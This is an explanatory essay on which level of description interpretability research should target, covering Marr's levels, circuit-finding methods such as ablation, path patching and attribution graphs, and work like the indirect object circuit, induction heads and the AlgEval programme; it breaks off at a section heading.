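# Which level of description interpretability should target: algorithms, implementations or circuits

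## Marr's three levels and where a circuit falls among them

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can follow every multiplication in the calculation, but this is far too detailed to serve as an explanation, so researchers look for a coarser description. They can describe the problem the network solves, the procedure it uses, or the parts that carry out the procedure. They disagree about which of these interpretability should seek, and they often argue in terms that the neuroscientist David Marr developed in the 1970s for the study of vision.

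In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) distinguished four levels: the nature of a computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed, and the hardware that realises the mechanisms. Marr (1982) gave three levels in his book *Vision*, and this version spread. The computational level describes what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level describes the representations the system uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementational level describes how physical parts (or, in a neural network, numerical ones) realise those representations and steps.

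### The cash register

Marr explained the levels with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. A full account at this level also explains why it adds rather than, say, multiplies, and Marr found the reason in what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the cashier, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately. Someone who buys an item and returns it for a refund should end up having spent nothing. These are the rules of arithmetic for zero, order, grouping and inverses, and Marr held that together they define addition. This description does not yet specify how the register represents numbers or what it is built from.

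To get from there to a working machine, a designer has to choose a notation for numbers and a procedure for handling them. Both choices belong to the algorithmic level. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each notation makes some facts about a number easier to see than others. Powers of ten stand out in Arabic numerals, and powers of two in binary. The notation also limits the choice of procedure, which is why multiplying in Roman numerals is hard. With Arabic numerals, the usual method of addition starts with the rightmost digits and carries a one when their sum exceeds nine. For 37 + 48 it gives 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1, then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 85. Another method starts at 37 and counts up 48 times. The two methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so they have the same description at the computational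 level.

A description at the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. These are wires and transistors in an electronic cash register, gears in a mechanical one, and a nervous system and a pencil when a child does sums. Marr remarked that the child and the cash register may well be using the same algorithm. He also gave the example of a computer that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, which played noughts and crosses using the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

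Many algorithms can therefore compute the same function, and each can be implemented in many ways. The levels still constrain one another to some degree. Connections are easier to add in a brain, where they grow in three dimensions, than on a flat chip, so algorithms that do many things at once suit brains better than conventional computers. In the epilogue to *Vision*, Marr answered "Not really" to the question of whether the levels are really independent, though he thought the computational description was fairly independent of the other two.

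Marr also observed that different algorithms for the same function tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information, so errors can help an outside observer discover which algorithm a system uses. A person who adds by columns and forgets to carry will make 37 + 48 come to 75, while a person who counts and loses their place will probably say 84 or 86. Marr and Poggio had relied on this sort of evidence in their work on stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use their first matching algorithm and that their second was roughly right, while their computational theory stayed the same. Marr was much more guarded about inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, at least until the investigator has a clear idea of what information the system needs to represent.

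### Levels of analysis and levels of organisation

Marr's three levels are levels of analysis, meaning different kinds of description of the same thing. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, warn against reading them as a scale of size, with the whole machine at the top and its smallest parts at the bottom. That reading confuses them with levels of organisation, where a whole sits above its parts, as a brain region sits above its neurons.

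Their example is the neural integrator, a group of brainstem cells that takes in signals about how fast the eyes are moving and puts out signals about where the eyes should be. At the computational level, the cells perform mathematical integration. They do so because an eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity over time, so a system that integrates velocity signals gets the position right, and one that factorised numbers would not. Studying the neurons more closely would not supply this part of the explanation, because it concerns the eyes. The algorithmic and implementational descriptions explain how the cells integrate.

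The confusion of level with size has some basis in the history of the idea. Poggio (2012) recalls in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that the scheme grew out of his earlier work with Werner Reichardt on the fly's visual system. The levels in that work were single cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal, which does look like a hierarchy of organisation. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation.

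*Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, an essay on the philosophy of cognitive science, argues that algorithm and implementation do not separate neatly. A computer contains processors, which contain arithmetic units and registers, which contain logic circuits, which contain logic gates. At each of these sizes, an investigator can ask what the item computes, by what algorithm, and with what parts. Carrying a digit is a step in a cash register's algorithm, but for the engineer who designs the carrying unit, it is a function with its own algorithm and parts. The three kinds of description can still be useful, but nobody can call something "the implementation" without first specifying which system and which function they are describing.

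### The parts of a language model

Most of the research in dispute concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. It then uses the last token's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

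The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Two sorts of component add to it. An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and brings over information from those that match. This is how the vector for "bat" can lose its animal associations when "baseball" has appeared earlier in the text. An MLP block (the initials stand for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what is already there. At the end of the network the residual stream at a given position is a sum,

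r = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where e is the token's starting vector and each c is the contribution of one attention head or MLP block. The contributions depend on each other, since each component takes as its input the stream as earlier components have left it.

An MLP block contains neurons, each of which is a single number that varies with the input. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 attempt to explain a network neuron by neuron, in which researchers had one language model, GPT-4, write short explanations of the neurons in a much smaller one, GPT-2. The explanations predicted activity well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for more than 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features, which are patterns of activity across neurons that each stand for one property of the input or output. Davies and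 Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, cite a feature that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is strongly active on text about the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, and only weakly active on other famous bridges.

A circuit is a small subgraph of a network's parts and connections that accounts for much of the network's performance on a given task. The investigator chooses what counts as a part. Early work started from single neurons, but large language models have too many of them. Davies and Khakzar note that later studies took the attention head as their smallest unit, which risks missing what the MLP blocks contribute.

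### Ablation and activation patching

Davies and Khakzar use the prompt "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" to illustrate how researchers find out which parts belong to a circuit. The name "Dursley" is split into two tokens, "Durs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "ley". A model can predict this without any prior information about the family, by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating the token that followed it. Researchers call this behaviour induction, and the induction circuit was among the first they identified in a transformer language model.

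Suppose a researcher suspects that an attention head belongs to the circuit. In an ablation, the researcher removes the head's contribution while the network processes the prompt, and compares the probability of "ley" with and without it. A large drop means that the head was contributing to the answer. In the sum above, zero ablation replaces the head's c with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over some reference set of texts. Mean ablation is usually the fairer test, because later parts of the network may rely on the head's typical output as if it were a constant, and setting it to zero can then damage them for reasons unrelated to repeated names.

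Activation patching needs a second prompt. Davies and Khakzar choose "Thus, the argument must be val", which the model would ordinarily continue with "id". The researcher records the suspected parts' activations on the Dursley prompt, then substitutes them for the same parts' activations while the model runs on the second prompt. If those parts carry the answer "ley", the model should now complete the word as "valley". Ablation measures what the network loses without a part. Patching is more specific because it shows whether a part's activity on one input is enough to shift the output on another in the predicted direction. Neither experiment rules out that other parts could have done the same job.

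Suppose the experiments have picked out two heads, one in an early layer and one in a later layer that uses its output. The two heads and the connection between them make up a circuit. In the usual account of induction, the early head marks every position with the token just before it, so the position of "ley" carries the mark "Durs". When "Durs" comes up a second time, the later head compares it with the marks, finds the match at "ley", and raises the probability of "ley" as the next token. An interpreted circuit is a circuit together with an account of what each part does.

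### What counts as a new task

People want a good description of a network partly to predict how it will perform on a new task. But "new task" is ambiguous, and arguments about the levels go wrong when participants mean different things by it.

A claim about a model's algorithm gives clear predictions when the task stays the same but the inputs are new. For example, the model that completed "Dursley" might be given a surname that was not in its training data, or a network that adds three-digit numbers might be given ten-digit numbers. Column addition with carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas a memorised table of sums fails on any pair it does not contain.

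In other cases the weights stay fixed and the task changes, as happens constantly with language models. Keller and Eisenmann describe it as a surprise of the field that models trained only to predict the next token can solve a vast range of tasks. A circuit found on one task helps to predict behaviour on another only to the extent that the network uses the same parts for both, which researchers have to check.

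The network can also face a different task after further training (fine-tuning), which changes its weights and possibly what each part does. Researchers may want to predict how quickly the network learns as well as how well it eventually performs, and one proposal even identifies a network's algorithm by the pattern of those learning speeds. Successful prediction in one of these cases does not guarantee success in another. For example, a head might be essential for completing any surname but play no part in arithmetic, and a few thousand steps of fine-tuning might change its function.

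### Where researchers place circuits

Marr wrote about brains, which nobody designed. With a language model, it is easy to fill in all three levels and learn nothing. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers understand the chips well, the software specifies exactly which matrices to multiply, and the developers chose the training objective. Yet the models show abilities that nobody predicted from these facts. Davies and Khakzar similarly object to calling the network's vectors its representations and the whole run from input to output its algorithm, because that description fits every network of that type and leaves out what the vectors represent.

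Some earlier work avoided this difficulty by applying Marr's levels to the process of training instead of the trained network. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) proposed the levels as a common framework for debates in which researchers kept talking past each other. Davies and Khakzar summarise the paper's treatment of the Deep Q-Network, a system that learns by trial and error which action to take. Its computational level is choosing the actions that earn the most reward, its algorithmic level is the learning algorithm, and its implementational level includes the choice of architecture, optimiser and settings. This is a sensible way to compare designs, but it has no place for circuits, which exist only in the trained network.

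Researchers agree fairly well about the computational level of a trained network. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) start from the training objective, which for language models is to predict the next token. A model trained this way should do better when the right answer is common text, even in tasks where how common it is should not matter. This prediction can be made from the objective without examining the model's internals. They report that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

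Papers disagree about where circuits belong. Davies and Khakzar put them at the algorithmic level, calling research on circuits "algorithmic interpretation" and distinguishing it from "semantic interpretation", the study of what a network represents. Keller and Eisenmann also put the analysis of circuits at the algorithmic level, but they put the analysis of single neurons at the implementational level. They support this with a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it first activated features for Texas, which then led to Austin. This chain reads like a procedure and can be described without mentioning neurons.

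Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position: We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*, place circuits below the algorithmic level. They want researchers to put algorithms first, and they describe much existing work as exploring "low-level circuit mechanisms". They propose starting with candidate algorithms for a task, such as the textbook methods for finding a route through a network of rooms, and then using circuit analysis to test which of them the model follows. They also expect that different mechanisms can carry out the same algorithmic primitive, a minimal operation such as copying a token. Marr made the same point with the child and the cash register, which can use the same algorithm despite their different physical makeup, and circuits here correspond to the register's wires.

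Ku and colleagues take a less settled position than either. In their discussion, they write that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels, and that explanations of such systems may cross it. But their table lists circuits, induction heads and activation patching under implementation. It reserves the algorithmic level for methods that work from behaviour, such as the study of systematic errors, much as Marr had connected that level with experiments on perception. Ku and colleagues therefore classify the induction circuit as implementation, while Davies and Khakzar offer it as a model case of algorithmic interpretation.

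The older literature on brains doesn't settle where a circuit belongs either. The 1976 scheme of Marr and Poggio had a separate level for mechanisms, between algorithms and hardware, where a circuit would fit well. Poggio's revised list of 2012 puts circuits and components at the bottom with hardware. Bechtel and Shagrir count some wiring diagrams as algorithmic. Their example, from cell biology, is a pair of elements that suppress each other. Under a wide range of conditions, such a pair acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen well below that point. Biologists can establish this without knowing which molecules play the two roles, and Bechtel and Shagrir take that independence to be the mark of the algorithmic level.

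By their criterion, much of the disagreement over circuits is verbal. A description of a circuit is implementational if it would be false had quite different parts done the work, and algorithmic if it would still be true. "Head 4 in layer 2 feeds head 7 in layer 5" is implementational, because it is false of a second network that was trained from another starting point and uses other heads. "Mark each position with the token before it, match the present token against the marks, and repeat what stands at the match" is true of both networks, so it is algorithmic. A bare subgraph shows only where in the network the work happens. An interpreted circuit also explains how the network does the work and which part performs each step, so it contains an algorithmic description and adds a claim about its implementation. Davies and Khakzar, like Keller and Eisenmann, use "circuit" mainly to mean an interpreted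 circuit, whereas the table by Ku and colleagues concerns the parts and the tools for manipulating them, but all of them could accept the same account of the Dursley prompt.

Choosing different words does not fully remove the blurring that Ku and colleagues mention, because nobody wrote down the algorithm of a trained network. A programmer who writes a sorting routine produces a text that exists apart from any machine, and anyone can compare the two. A trained network has only its weights, which serve as both program and machinery, so an investigator has to decide how coarse a description to give before there is an algorithm to discuss. For example, "Match the present token against the marks" is one step in the account of induction, but inside the attention head the network multiplies vectors, turns the products into proportions and takes a weighted average. The objection in *Competence,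 Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* therefore applies in full, since a single step in a coarse description is a function that a finer description has to explain.

The other remaining difference concerns the order of work. Eberle and colleagues complain that research on circuits often proceeds without clear hypotheses. A year earlier, Davies and Khakzar had observed nearly the opposite. As far as they knew, every circuit found in a real language model had required someone to specify the full algorithm beforehand, which made it hard to discover an algorithm that nobody had thought of. The two papers are partly discussing different studies. Eberle and colleagues cite early work on image networks and on induction heads, while Davies and Khakzar exclude work on small models trained for research, and they count the induction work as part of this. Still, relabelling circuits as algorithmic or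 implementational does not answer the substantive question of whether an investigator who starts from the parts, with no algorithm in mind, can arrive at one.

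## The case for circuits

The researchers who began the study of circuits thought it was possible to work from a network's parts to an algorithm, because they believed they had done it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of work on the neurons of vision networks, mainly InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, a hypothesis they called universality. They described these claims as speculative and meant them partly as advice about how to study networks.

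Olah and colleagues' best-developed example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each responding to a curved edge at a particular orientation. A curve detector takes most of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights that connect it to an earlier detector of the same orientation form a picture of the curve, with large positive values along the line and small or negative values around it. The weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. A researcher can see from these weights that the neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. To test this explanation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to match it, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

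Other neurons were harder to explain. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also has a clean car detector in one layer but spreads that information in the next layer over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, but it makes the weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

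*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* offers only anecdotal evidence for universality, mostly that curve detectors and a few other simple features appear in several vision networks. The paper suggests that the study of circuits would not collapse if universality were false, but that researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

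### Why start from the weights

In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. Compiling turns readable code into binary instructions and usually discards the variable names. A network's weights correspond to the instructions, its activations to the computer's memory, and its architecture to the processor. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to a reverse engineer who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what it connects, so Olah concluded that finding features, which correspond to variables, is arguably the central task.

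The main argument for starting with circuits comes from a comparison with ordinary software. Nobody can test a language model on every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Programmers can't test ordinary software on every input either, but they can read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, and they determine what the network will do on prompts nobody has tried. A description based on behaviour covers only the cases someone tested, plus whatever the investigator is willing to extrapolate.

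Olah considered the reply that only realistic inputs matter. He once found it attractive, but came to think that realistic inputs also vary in far too many ways, since almost any object can enter a photograph from any side. A more serious difficulty is that the weights help only people who can understand them. Olah accepted this, and warned that understanding them should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. A network also never had source code to recover. We can therefore conclude that the weights contain the information, but not how much of it people can extract.

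A second reason for starting low is that people may guess wrongly about what a network does. Olah and colleagues reported that many neurons puzzled them at first and matched no feature they would have predicted. For example, InceptionV1 contains neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. The researchers later saw that these neurons are useful for finding the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. An investigator who started with a list of plausible features would probably have missed them. For the same reason, Olah preferred to define a feature as one of the independent units into which a network's activity divides, rather than as a property that people can name.

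Claims about circuits are also small enough to test. Olah and colleagues argued that it is very hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about the behaviour of a whole network. But someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could eventually break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits.

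### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted such an explanation for a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, and used whole heads, which are coarser than features, as the parts of their explanation. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure finds it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

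Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affected the answer directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They developed path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes a head's activity only along chosen routes to later parts of the network. This separates the head's direct effect on a later part from effects that pass through other heads. They took the replacement activity from sentences of the same form that used three unrelated names and repeated none of them. They found 26 heads of seven types.

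At "went", previous token heads record that the token before it was "John". At the second "John", two types of head detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads match the second "John" to the record at "went", as in the Dursley example, but here the match mainly indicates where "John" appeared earlier rather than predicting the next token.

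The remaining steps take place at the final "to", where the network has to produce a name. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and bring information about the repetition to the end of the sentence. Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to. The S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and that the position has the larger effect.

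Two types of head do not fit the simple procedure. Negative name mover heads lower the probability of the name they attend to, perhaps because this limits the penalty in training when the model is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally do not supply the answer, but they do so when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating all the name movers at once, and were surprised that performance fell by only 5 per cent.

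They measured faithfulness by the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it turns them into probabilities. The full model's average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary". Mean-ablating everything outside the circuit except the MLP blocks reduced the gap by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance, with odds of about 22 to 1.

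A circuit can be highly faithful and still leave out parts the model uses, as the backup heads show. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model, then checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left a difference of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the circuit's whole performance. The model evidently has ways to get the answer that the 26 heads do not cover.

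According to the account, the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, so repeating both names should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day between the two halves of the example, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the heads were doing in them.

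Researchers still use this circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong. The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it, so an automated system that appears to discover it may only be recalling it from training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main types of head, though GPT-5 wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

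### Looking for parts that recur

Explaining one sentence pattern in one small model is a modest result for this much work. If every task had its own circuit, the full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Researchers therefore looked for parts that do the same job in many places.

Induction heads were the first strong candidate. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wrote the rule these heads follow as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In "Dursley", A is "Durs" and B is "ley". They identified induction heads by feeding a model a sequence of random tokens twice. On the repeat, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token the first time and make that token more likely as the next output. Since the tokens are random, the model cannot have memorised which one follows which. The rule works for any A and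 B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads were responsible for much more than literal repetition. Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts because they have more context, an improvement called in-context learning. In the models they studied, most of this improvement appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

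Later work confirmed that induction heads matter but complicated the account of what they do. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that ablating 1 per cent of the induction heads substantially reduces a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words rather than single tokens and contributes to tasks such as translating words. With the token-copying heads ablated, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Copying also cannot solve some tasks. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then asks for Egypt's partner. "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the original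 rule cannot produce it.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found another recurring part, the successor head, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2". They tested each head on eight such sequences and counted it as a successor head if it favoured the correct next item for more than half of the tokens. They found successor heads in several families of language model, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

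The same heads can handle days, months and numbers because the model represents an item's place in its sequence partly separately from the sequence it belongs to. Roughly,

vector for "February" = second place + month.

Gould and colleagues also found features that represent the last digit of a token's place in its sequence. One of these is active for "2", "32", "172", "February" and "twelve". They trained a simple classifier to identify the last digit from the vectors for numerals, and it was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. They regarded all this as evidence for a weak form of universality. But successor heads also do other jobs, so finding one in a model does not reveal everything it does.

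Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether larger structures recur as well. They first found the indirect object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a bigger version of the model. Then they chose a task with different wording and grammar that seemed to call for a similar procedure, since both tasks require the model to choose one item from a list in the prompt and copy it. In the new task, the prompt lists three objects, for example a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

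Path patching identified the 2 per cent of heads that mattered most in each task. Of the 32 heads in the comparison, the two tasks shared 25, or 78 per cent. In both tasks, some heads detected a repeated word and mover heads copied the answer. Between these two steps, the tasks relied on different heads to steer the mover heads. In the sentences about names, inhibition heads steered them away from the wrong name. In the colour task, other heads, called content gatherers, steered them towards the object in the question. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their effect over all the colours and did not help.

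GPT-2 Medium always chose one of the three colours in the question, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Based on the indirect object circuit, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong to intervene. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence, because they paid less attention to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the account of the indirect object circuit.

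Two other tasks shared far fewer components with these, as the authors expected. The circuit for completing a date range with a later year shared only 3 of its 18 components with the indirect object circuit, and the circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of 16. In GPT-2 XL, a still larger model, the ten most important heads for names and the ten for colours did not overlap, although many of the heads had similar functions. Later tests of whether circuits are task-specific have used many more tasks.

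### Attribution graphs

By this time, many circuit researchers doubted that attention heads and MLP blocks were the right parts to study, because each one does too many unrelated things. Superposition had made single neurons unsuitable too. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described resolving superposition as the focus of Olah's group's research. The group aimed to study features again, as in the work on vision, but to look for them across groups of neurons.

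*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using features. Training penalises this network for using many features at once, so only a few are active on any given token, and people can often tell what these stand for. The researchers then replace the MLP blocks with the features. In tests on an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. These were fairly hard cases, since the tests excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence.

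Half the time is not good enough to explain a particular answer, so for each prompt they add a correction for whatever the features miss. They also fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, at the values they had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They can then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are mainly the active features, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs. An edge shows how much one feature contributes to another:

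contribution = activity of the first feature × weight between the two.

For example, a feature with activity 2 and a connecting weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the next feature, whose total input is the sum of all such contributions. A full graph can have millions of edges, so a program removes the less influential parts, and researchers group the remaining features by meaning. The replacement model can match the original's outputs while working differently, so the researchers also suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether the predicted changes follow.

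In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and that they influenced the final word. The researchers had expected the model to write the second line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at the line break, the probability of the final word changed. The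 same intervention on other tokens had no effect.

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the features. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. A graph of the sentence about Mary and John would therefore leave out the central step of that circuit, the effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name movers' attention.

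Anthropic has since released its tools for the method as open source, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations to replicate and extend the results. Work in 2026 has tested the rhyming result on more models with simpler techniques. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits like those in Haiku, and finds that steering (adding a chosen vector to a model's activations) can change the coming rhyme in many models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in models from three families, but activation patching showed that only one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, relied on it. The two results are compatible, since steering can change a model's output through activity that the model would not normally use. Planning at the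 line break may therefore be less common than the steering experiments suggest.

### Whether anyone can start without a hypothesis

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman argued in 2021 that nobody examines data without hypotheses, and Eberle and colleagues use this argument against research on circuits. If they are right, a researcher who claims to start from the parts alone still has expectations, but has not written them down for others to criticise.

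Some of the best work on circuits began with expectations. Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because they could see a simple algorithm for it. Their comparison sentences use three different names to remove the information that a name is repeated, which makes sense only if they already suspected that repetition matters.

Circuit researchers can concede this and still defend their approach, because they need a method that can prove their expectations wrong. In the rhyming couplet example, Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, but the graph suggested that it planned its rhyme, and they then tested this on the original model. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to suit the results. Davies and Khakzar had noticed a pattern in which researchers identify the algorithm first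 and the circuit second, but here the researchers started with the wrong algorithm and still found the circuit.

This reply doesn't show that researchers can do without hypotheses. Planning was already a familiar idea, so the graph helped the researchers choose between two possibilities people had thought of. The texture neurons in InceptionV1 are a better example of something nobody had proposed, but they are features rather than algorithms. The backup name movers were also a surprise, but Wang and colleagues found them while testing an algorithm they already had in mind. Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has tens of thousands of edges, so researchers still have to decide which to follow and which features belong together.

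## The case for algorithms

Research on circuits has identified many model components that do recognisable jobs, such as copying a name, noticing a repetition or naming the day after Monday. Eberle and colleagues object that these findings are still fragments. No theory explains how the components combine to solve a problem, so a researcher could understand dozens of attention heads and still not know how a model plans a route. They want researchers to look for algorithmic primitives, which they compare to a vocabulary, and for the rules by which a model combines them, which they compare to a grammar.

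A person who knows the words and grammar of a language can understand sentences they have never seen. If language models combine primitives in a similar way, researchers who knew the primitives and how they combine could start on a new task with much of the work already done. Whether models work this way is an open question. Eberle and colleagues cite evidence on both sides, and they accept that a model may instead rely on memorised answers or on learned shortcuts that compress many steps into one.

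Their programme, AlgEval, has five steps:

1. Build a library of primitives, using both the theory of algorithms and observations of models.
2. Collect simple tasks that need particular primitives, such as copying a sequence of tokens that are all different.
3. Build a library of the mechanisms that carry out the primitives, along with the tools for detecting them.
4. Analyse composition, meaning how primitives combine across layers and across the text a model writes, and whether the same combinations recur in other tasks and models.
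5. Use ablations and other interventions to check what each primitive contributes.

Circuits belong to the third step. Eberle and colleagues count operations from the indirect object circuit, such as detecting a duplicate, among the primitives that researchers have already found. But they expect a primitive to be useful in many kinds of task, and a part of one circuit may not be.

### Representations and operations

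An algorithm consists of operations on representations, and people can easily mistake evidence about the representations for evidence about the operations. Davies and Khakzar therefore separate semantic interpretation (of representations) from algorithmic interpretation (of operations). For a network that adds numbers, a semantic finding might be that some pattern of activity represents the carried digit. That finding alone would not show that the network adds the columns from right to left.

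The usual methods for finding representations also have weaknesses. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activity. Davies and Khakzar point out that the classifier may pick up information the model never uses, and that a powerful enough classifier may learn the task by itself. Methods that discover features automatically don't require researchers to choose properties in advance, but someone then has to name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

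Researchers can test a feature's name by intervening on the feature. When they strengthen the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, the model brings up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions. But this does not rule out that other features contribute as much, or that the intervention changed something else. Davies and Khakzar discuss causal abstraction as a way to unify the two kinds of interpretation. This method matches interventions on an algorithm's variables with interventions on a network's parts, but by 2024 researchers had applied it only to toy models or to one layer at a time.

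### Searching a small graph

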